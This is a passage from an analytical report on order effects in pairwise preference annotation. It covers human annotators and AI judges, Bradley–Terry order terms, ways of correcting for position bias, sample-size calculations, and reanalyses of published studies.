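Researchers could test these explanations by sorting the pairs by quality. They would randomize the order of the responses, have people rate each response on its own, and compare the pairs where both responses are good with those where both are poor. If the second response does better among good pairs and worse among poor ones, annotators are comparing it with a first response that they remember less well or examine less closely. The opposite pattern would point to distortion. If the first response does better in both groups, settling is the simplest explanation.

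With 1,000 pairs in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, small enough to detect the gap between 54% and 46%. PreferRead has enough trials for this but no separate quality ratings, so someone would have to add them.

The first result would still leave two possible explanations, direction of comparison and fading memory. A longer delay between the two responses could help separate these explanations, because it should strengthen an effect that comes from forgetting. Canic and Pachur propose a related test, in which people do another task between seeing the last option and choosing. If the last option then loses some of its advantage, memory was contributing to that advantage.

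Direction of comparison also predicts that pairs with no unique features will show no effect, and that the effect will weaken if annotators list reasons before they judge, as it did in Hodges's experiments. Her analysis of what people wrote suggests that listing reasons made them consider the unique features of both options, not only those of the second. Annotators who explain a choice after making it wouldn't get this benefit.

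NVIDIA's data already allow a rougher version of the test. A researcher could take pairs with equal helpfulness ratings and compare those rated four or five with those rated one or two. A clear difference between the two groups would be informative even if NVIDIA put more of the stronger models second, because that would tend to raise the second response's share in both groups.

The people who rated the responses had seen them as a pair, so the order may have changed the ratings as well as the choice. If the order lowered the second response's rating, then the second response in a pair with equal ratings is the better one. Scores from a program that reads each response separately would avoid this problem, unless its training data had the same fault.

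Ratings are also unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one annotator who rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, but when annotators in the same dataset rated nearly identical exchanges, their two scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. If a researcher sorts pairs by a single rating, some good pairs will end up among the poor ones, which makes any difference between the groups look smaller. Averaging several people's ratings would help.

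The gaze and mouse records from Chang and colleagues come with ratings of both responses on a five-point scale, so researchers could use them to see how the result depends on which response people actually read first. But with only 695 comparisons, the margin of error for the difference between two equal groups would be more than seven percentage points.

### From one pair to the next

Annotators usually judge many pairs in a session. As with comparisons of two essays, drift in their standards and contrast with the previous pair largely cancel in the choice. Suppose the annotator's opinion of each response is its quality, $q$, plus an adjustment, $d$, for how harsh or generous the annotator is at that moment. Then the difference between the two is

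$$(q_1 + d) - (q_2 + d) = q_1 - q_2$$

The adjustment doesn't affect which response the annotator chooses, but it does affect ratings and "both bad" verdicts, which depend on whether the responses meet a minimum standard. For instance, an annotator who requires at least 5 out of 10 would choose the better of two responses scored 6 and 5. If the annotator were two points harsher an hour later, the same responses would score 4 and 3, and the annotator would still prefer the same one but call both bad.

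The cancellation isn't perfect, for several reasons:

- With long responses, the annotator reads the second several minutes after the first, so $d$ may have changed in between.
- Contrast can be specific to one quality. After a beautifully concise pair, a long-winded response may seem worse than usual, and its shorter rival benefits. Interviewers showed this kind of contrast when they rated separate qualities.
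- A tired annotator may choose more carelessly, which moves the results closer to 50–50 without favouring either side.
- An annotator who has chosen the left response four times in a row may feel that the right one is due, much as interviewers became less likely to say yes straight after a yes. This would cause individual errors but no overall lean.

The most direct evidence on drift among annotators comes from a simpler task. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied 908 Americans who each labelled 50 randomly ordered tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive.

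The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. About 15 people labelled each tweet, and all of them saw it at the same place in the order. If a few especially nasty tweets came early, all 15 or so of their labels would add to the trend. But the reported standard errors, 0.00015 and 0.00016 per place, match those calculated by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. If a third of the variation in labels comes from the tweets themselves, the correct standard errors are about 2.4 times as large. The trend for hateful tweets would then not be significant, and the trend for offensive ones would be much less certain. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of the randomisation could explain the result. Because the order never varied, they also couldn't test for contrast or assimilation.

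They suggest that tiredness or boredom is the cause, but their results on this are mixed. Some annotators labeled all 50 tweets for offensive language and then for hate speech, and the share they called hateful fell by almost six percentage points over the second pass. Others did the two passes in the opposite order and showed no significant trend in either. If tiredness were the main cause, both groups should have shown a decline in the second pass.

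The order of the questions about a single tweet made a larger difference. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the hate-speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Changing the order of questions about helpfulness, correctness and verbosity could likewise change the ratings. But this would affect both responses in a pair, so most of the effect should cancel out when annotators choose between them.

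Researchers still tend to leave this kind of order effect out of their analyses. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive language, lists item order among the influences it doesn't account for.

### Does order matter much for annotators?

There is a good case that the order effect seen in contests doesn't carry over to comparing two long responses. In two datasets with random positions, annotators showed almost no preference for either side. NVIDIA's newer data are also nearly even, with responses about twice as long as PreferRead's. The preference for one side in NVIDIA's older data is small and may not be an order effect. Several causes of order effects in contests can't affect a choice between two fixed texts, and annotators can reread anything they have forgotten.

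These results warrant caution because they are mostly about short texts and overall averages. Readers forget more and get more tired with longer responses, and rechecking the first response takes more effort. An average near 50% can also hide order effects in opposite directions. The forum experiment shows that readers can clearly prefer one position.

For responses of up to about 200 words, the first case is stronger, at least for an overall lean. For responses of 900 words, neither case is convincing. The large effects in tastings are probably still too high as estimates for long responses, because the wines were identical and many people found the gums hard to tell apart. Two long responses usually have some real difference that the annotator can use to choose between them. An order effect is most likely to decide the choice when two long responses are about equally good and the annotator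 can't quickly check which is right.

| Cause | Could it affect a choice between two long responses? | Which response gains | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performers and audiences | No | Neither | The text can't change |
| Taste and smell | Unlikely | Neither | Tasting experiments involve the senses, though some results have other explanations |
| Memory loss and sensation weighting | Possible, more so with length | Second if both are good, first if both are poor | Li and Epley's experiments; re-reading should weaken it |
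| Calibration | Possible if annotators rate first, unlikely otherwise | Second if both are good, first if both are poor | Exams and sports; no scale in a simple choice |
| Fading attention | Likely | Either | Annotators skip more towards the end even of short responses |
| Settling | Possible | First | Wine and gum, but not PreferRead |
| Direction of comparison | Possible | Second if both are good, first if both are poor | Experiments with other options; neutral wording and re-reading should weaken it |
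| Distortion | Possible, especially for vague or subjective text | First if it is good, perhaps second if the first is poor | Experiments with information given in pieces |
| Belief adjustment | Possible | Second if annotators update as they read, often first if they decide at the end | Experiments with evidence about one question |
| Drift and contrast between pairs | Unlikely, but likely to affect ratings and "both bad" verdicts | Neither on average | Grading and interviews; weaker evidence from tweets |

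## Measuring and correcting order effects in preference data

The basic Bradley–Terry model counts any advantage from position as part of an item's strength. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver corrected this by adding one parameter for the effect of order.

### The order term

The extra number, $\kappa$, is the advantage of coming first:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}} + \kappa$$

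The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when both responses have a 50% chance. A positive $\kappa$ is a primacy effect and a negative one is a recency effect.

Sports analysts use the same term for home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives Davidson and Beaver's version, which multiplies instead of adding:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{\gamma\,\pi_{\text{first}}}{\gamma\,\pi_{\text{first}} + \pi_{\text{second}}}$$

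Here $\pi$ is a competitor's strength and $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the competitors are equally strong, the first one wins twice as often as it loses. The multiplication becomes an addition on a logarithmic scale, as *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains, so $\kappa$ is the logarithm of $\gamma$.

Analysts don't need to write their own software for this. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a package that offers the order term as an option. A developer could also add it to the training of a reward model:

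$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + a\kappa)}}\right)$$

The variable $a$ is 1 if the chosen response came first and −1 if it came second. Training would estimate $\kappa$ along with the scores, and the developer would leave $\kappa$ out when using the reward model. This requires a dataset that still records which response came first.

A single order term may be too simple. If annotators favour the second of two good responses and the first of two poor ones, the two effects could cancel and leave $\kappa$ near zero. In chess, the order effect may similarly depend on strength, with stronger players making better use of the white pieces, according to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025). An analyst can let $\kappa$ vary with the quality of the pair, or estimate a separate $\kappa$ for each annotator, but either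 approach needs more data.

### When strength and order can't be separated

Suppose a developer compares a new chatbot with an old one and always puts the new one on the left. The new chatbot wins 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. It may be stronger by 0.41, or the two may be equally strong and being on the left may add 0.41. Both explanations predict a 60% win rate, so collecting more votes in the same order won't show which is right. Adding more old chatbots doesn't help either if they always appear on the right.

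Swapping the sides makes it possible to separate a chatbot's strength from the effect of order. If a new chatbot wins 60% of the time on the left and 56% on the right, its log-odds of winning are 0.41 and 0.24. Their average, 0.32, is its lead in strength over the other chatbot. Half the difference between them, 0.08, is the order term, which here favors the left side.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that an analyst can sometimes estimate the order term without swapping any pair. Suppose chatbot A always appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Adding the log-odds for the left side in all three pairings gives

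$$(s_A - s_B + \kappa) + (s_B - s_C + \kappa) + (s_C - s_A + \kappa) = 3\kappa$$

The strengths cancel and only the order term remains. This assumes that each chatbot has one fixed strength. If people really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pairing draws attention to a different quality, the calculation will wrongly include that cycle in the order effect. Showing each pair in both orders avoids this risk.

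Order is easier to correct for than length. An analyst can swap two responses without changing either, but a long response is long in every comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for long responses from the quality of those responses. In 48 sets of verdicts from AI judges, every assumed size of the length preference fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Their solution is to write the same content at two lengths.

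### What a random order leaves behind

Chatbot rankings often use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one Bradley–Terry unit is about 174 points.

The table shows how two order effects, a small lean and a large one, would change the results for a response that is half a unit stronger than its rival and should win 62.2% of the time. The small lean comes from NVIDIA's older data, where 53.3% of preferences favored Response 2, and is treated here as if order were its only cause. The large lean comes from a comparison of two identical wines, where tasters chose the first 70% of the time.

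| | Small lean | Large lean |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured position's share when the responses are equal | 53.3% | 70% |
| Size of the order term | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| The same in Elo points | 23 | 147 |
| Stronger response wins from the favoured position | 65.3% | 79.4% |
| Stronger response wins from the other position | 59.1% | 41.4% |
| Average over both positions | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Measured lead in Elo points (true lead: 87) | 86 | 73 |

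Random order removes the favouritism, but under the large lean the stronger response's measured lead shrinks from 87 points to 73. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the two orders always pulls unequal pairs towards 50% when there is an order effect, but never past it. For closely matched responses, the measured lead is roughly the true lead multiplied by

$$4p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the favoured position's share when the responses are equal. A 53.3% lean therefore shrinks the lead by only 0.4%, and a 70% lean shrinks it by 16%. Including the order term in the model removes the shrinkage.

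Individual verdicts remain less reliable. Under the large lean, the stronger response loses most of the comparisons in which it is in the worse position. This matters for reward models because many training pairs have only one verdict, with no second verdict in the opposite order to offset an error.

Showing each response first in exactly half its comparisons is slightly better than choosing the order by coin toss each time. In this example, it would reduce the random variation in the win rate by 15% under the large lean but only 0.4% under the small one.

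### What each design costs

Random assignment costs almost nothing, but the other ways of testing for an order effect require extra verdicts.

| Design | Extra cost | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, with positions recorded | Almost none | An overall lean | Opposite leans can cancel |
| Both orders, shown to different people | A second verdict on each pair | Which kinds of pair have an order effect | People also disagree for other reasons |
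| Both orders, shown to the same person | A second reading of each pair | Each annotator's own lean | People may remember their first verdict |
| Two identical responses | Verdicts with no training value | A lean when there is no difference in quality | Overstates the effect on ordinary pairs |

Showing both orders to different people may require no extra verdicts if a project already collects several per pair. NVIDIA's vendor, for example, could have shown some of each task's annotators the responses in the opposite order. The results for one pair are weak evidence of an order effect, since two people often disagree even when they see the same order. But over hundreds of pairs, these ordinary disagreements should favour each position equally.

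Showing the same annotator a pair again with the order swapped helps identify individuals who strongly favour one side. Waiting several days makes them less likely to remember their first verdict. Some pairs should also be repeated in their original order, because people change their minds even when the order stays the same. If annotators change 20% of their verdicts on unswapped pairs and 22% on swapped ones, order probably doesn't explain most of the changes.

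Comparing identical responses gives the clearest result, as it did with wine, but annotators can recognize identical texts more easily than tasters can recognize identical wines. They may then choose at random or suspect a trick. The interface also has to force a choice, or most people will sensibly call it a tie. Even then, the test can't detect effects of the direction of comparison, which occur only when each response has something the other lacks.

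### How many choices are enough?

Suppose order shifts one position's share from 50% to 53%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a project needs about 2,200 choices with the order randomised:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.47}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}200$$

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many choices, so detecting a share of 51.5% takes about 8,700. Testing whether the share is three points higher for long pairs than for short pairs takes about 4,400 choices from each group.

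These figures assume that the choices are independent, which isn't true if some annotators favour the left and others the right. Suppose each annotator's share of left choices typically differs from the average by ten points. The project would then need about 3,000 choices in total if each annotator made 10, and about 6,400 if each made 50. Recruiting more annotators is therefore better than giving the same ones more work.

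Showing every pair in both orders reduces the number of choices the test needs, because differences in quality cancel exactly. If about 80% of people would prefer the better response in each pair, the test needs about 1,400 choices instead of 2,200. But those choices cover only 700 pairs, which is a drawback for a developer who wants varied training data.

Large effects can be detected with far fewer choices. About 190 choices between identical responses would be enough to detect one side being chosen 60% of the time, and about 47 would be enough to detect a single annotator who chooses one side 70% of the time. Failing to find an effect that large wouldn't rule out a smaller one.

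### Why the reversal rate doesn't measure bias

The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places. It includes reversals caused by random inconsistency as well as by order effects, so a judge who decides by tossing a coin reverses on about half of all pairs without favouring either position.

A reversal means that the judge chose the same position both times. Counting the two kinds of reversal separately gives much more information. The lean, which is the first position's share of choices minus the second's, equals

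$$\text{lean} = \text{first position chosen twice} - \text{second position chosen twice}$$

The next table applies this to hypothetical judges whose two verdicts on a pair are independent.

| Judge | First chosen twice | Second chosen twice | Reversal rate | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the better response 80% of the time in either order | 16% | 16% | 32% | 0 |
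| Picks the second of two equal responses 53.3% of the time | 21.8% | 28.4% | 50.2% | −6.6 points |
| Picks the first of two equal responses 70% of the time | 49% | 9% | 58% | +40 points |
| Always picks the first | 100% | 0% | 100% | +100 points |

A judge who picks at random and a judge with a small recency effect can have almost the same reversal rate, and differ only in how much they favor one position overall. However, order effects in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving no overall preference for either position. To detect them, researchers need to compare the reversal rate with how often the judge changes a verdict when the same pair is shown again in the same order.

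### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because the models are much cheaper than people. Tests for order effects are also much more common for AI judges than for human judges, because researchers can give an AI judge the same pair in both orders without the first comparison influencing the second.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four AI judges then each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner every time. The researchers also tried putting the article before the summaries and after them.

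| AI judge | Reversals, article before | Lean | Reversals, article after | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | +51 | 33% | −18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | −7 | 46% | −26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | +4 | 49% | −32 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | +13 | 24% | −1 |

Moving the article reversed the position bias of three of the four judges. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge's position bias therefore depends partly on the prompt's layout, and a correction estimated with one layout may increase the bias with another.

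GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs when the article came last, yet its choices were almost evenly split between the positions. Much of this reversal was ordinary inconsistency, since about 15% of its verdicts changed when Zarei and colleagues repeated identical requests on a subset of the articles. Fewer than 2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed in the same test, so inconsistency explains almost none of its 46% reversal rate.

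An order effect and inconsistency are harder to separate when a study randomises the order on every repeat. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same responses to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's usual verdict on that question. Since the order varied between repeats, either an order effect or inconsistency could have contributed.

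Yagubyan also reports that on 72% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini usually chose response A, and interprets this as a preference for the first position. But it isn't clear whether "A" means whichever response came first or a particular response whose position varied. If it means a particular response, GPT-4o-mini may have preferred those responses regardless of position. Zarei and colleagues found instead that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position, as did Xu and colleagues.

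Xu and colleagues estimated order terms for several judges and found large effects in both directions. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B had an order term of +1.08, so it would choose the first of two equal responses 75% of the time. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had an order term of −1.30, so it would choose the second 79% of the time.

Giving judges the option to call a tie often increased order effects in Zarei and colleagues' study. When judges compared overall quality, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of the eight cases, partly because judges called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, but having the option raised its share of first-position choices from 76% to 85% when the article came first.

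The researchers got better results by having judges assess four qualities separately, write an analysis of each summary before comparing them, and call ties. Adding the written analysis and ties reduced inconsistency by 44–65%. But the judges called a tie in both orders more than half the time, and consistently picked a winner in only 9–29% of comparisons. A developer who needs a winner for every pair would gain little from this.

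### Comparing AI judges with people

The AI judges' reversal rates of 24–53% cannot be compared directly with the 53.3% share in NVIDIA's data as measures of bias, because a reversal rate counts changed verdicts while the NVIDIA share counts wins for a position. Measuring a reversal rate for people would require the same annotators to judge the same pairs twice, and neither NVIDIA's nor PreferRead's data provides such repeat judgments.

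Even the leans toward one position aren't directly comparable. The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study covered the same article at nearly the same length, so most pairs were probably close in quality. PreferRead's pairs may have differed more in quality, which would give order less influence on the choice. In a figure for hundreds of annotators, individual preferences for the left and right can also cancel out, while an AI judge's figure describes just one judge.

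The gap is large enough that these differences may not explain all of it. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary 76% of the time when the article came first, while PreferRead's annotators split their choices almost evenly. A fair test would give people and AI judges the same pairs in both orders, and repeat some pairs in the same order to measure inconsistency.

### A study that randomised partway through

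In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Each worker rated five responses to a task on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could accept the response without edits. The responses could be up to 700 words, about twice the maximum in PreferRead.

The researchers showed the responses in a fixed order until 4 February, collecting 12,640 ratings, then randomised the order and collected another 48,205. They mainly wanted to know how quickly AI performance declines as tasks get longer, which they measured as the change in log-odds of an acceptable response when a task takes ten times as long.

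| Ratings | Change in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | −0.361 | 0.035 |
| Random order | −0.243 | 0.019 |
| All, unadjusted | −0.269 | 0.017 |
| All, after adjusting the fixed-order ratings | −0.263 | 0.017 |

If 60% of responses are acceptable at one task length, the fixed-order figure implies a drop of about nine percentage points for tasks ten times as long, compared with about six for the random-order figure. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but randomisation may not be the cause, since the workers and tasks may also have changed between the two periods.

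Mertens and colleagues adjusted the earlier ratings to match what a random order would have produced:

$$\tilde{R} = R + \hat{\beta} + \hat{\gamma}_k$$

$R$ is the original rating and $\hat{\beta}$ is the general difference between the two periods. $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is how much ratings in position $k$ differed from those in a reference position, such as the first, during the fixed-order period.

This formula seems to be wrong. Suppose the first response averaged 7.0 and the fifth 6.6 in the fixed-order period, and 7.0 and 6.9 in the later, random-order period. Ratings of the fifth response should rise by 0.3 to match the later period, but the formula lowers them by 0.4, to 6.2. Adding the change in the gap between the two positions would give the right answer, so this may be a misprint.

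Even a correct version of the adjustment could introduce errors if the fixed order gave certain AI models certain positions. For example, if a weak model was always in the fifth position, raising the ratings there would hide a real difference in quality. The conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment, though, because the random-order ratings alone support the researchers' argument that performance declines only gradually with task length.

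Those ratings could also provide some of the missing evidence on longer responses. With nearly 10,000 ratings in each position, comparing the first and fifth positions would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point on the nine-point scale. The comparison would show whether workers become harsher or more generous as they read, but not which of two responses they would choose.

### Correcting AI judges with human votes

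Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, combines many cheap AI verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. It first estimates and removes a separate order term for each AI judge, then finds the ranking that the AI judges broadly share. Finally, it uses the human verdicts to adjust that ranking, relying less on the AI judges where they conflict with people.

The researchers tested DIAL on over 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges that compared every pair in both orders. To imitate a badly designed study, they kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons for the five judges most sensitive to order. They then added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time. DIAL predicted human choices about as accurately as before, while methods without an order term became less accurate.

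This doesn't remove order effects from the human votes, because the part of the model that describes people has no order term. If annotators favour one position and some chatbots appear there more often, DIAL will count the extra wins as a real human preference.

Public votes suggest that order effects may not matter much for chatbot rankings. The researchers' largest dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena. It has 2,771 votes for response A and 2,659 for response B, so A won 51.0% of the votes that had a winner, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. If A was always on the same side, that side's advantage is about seven Elo points, which could easily be due to chance. The votes concern early chatbots, so they are weak evidence about long responses from current models.

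The ranking code that Chatbot Arena published in 2023 and 2024 did not account for whether a response appeared as A or B. Its logistic regression had no intercept, the term that would capture an advantage for A. As long as the site assigns sides at random, a lean that gave one side 51% of the votes would shrink the estimated gaps between chatbots by less than 0.1%.
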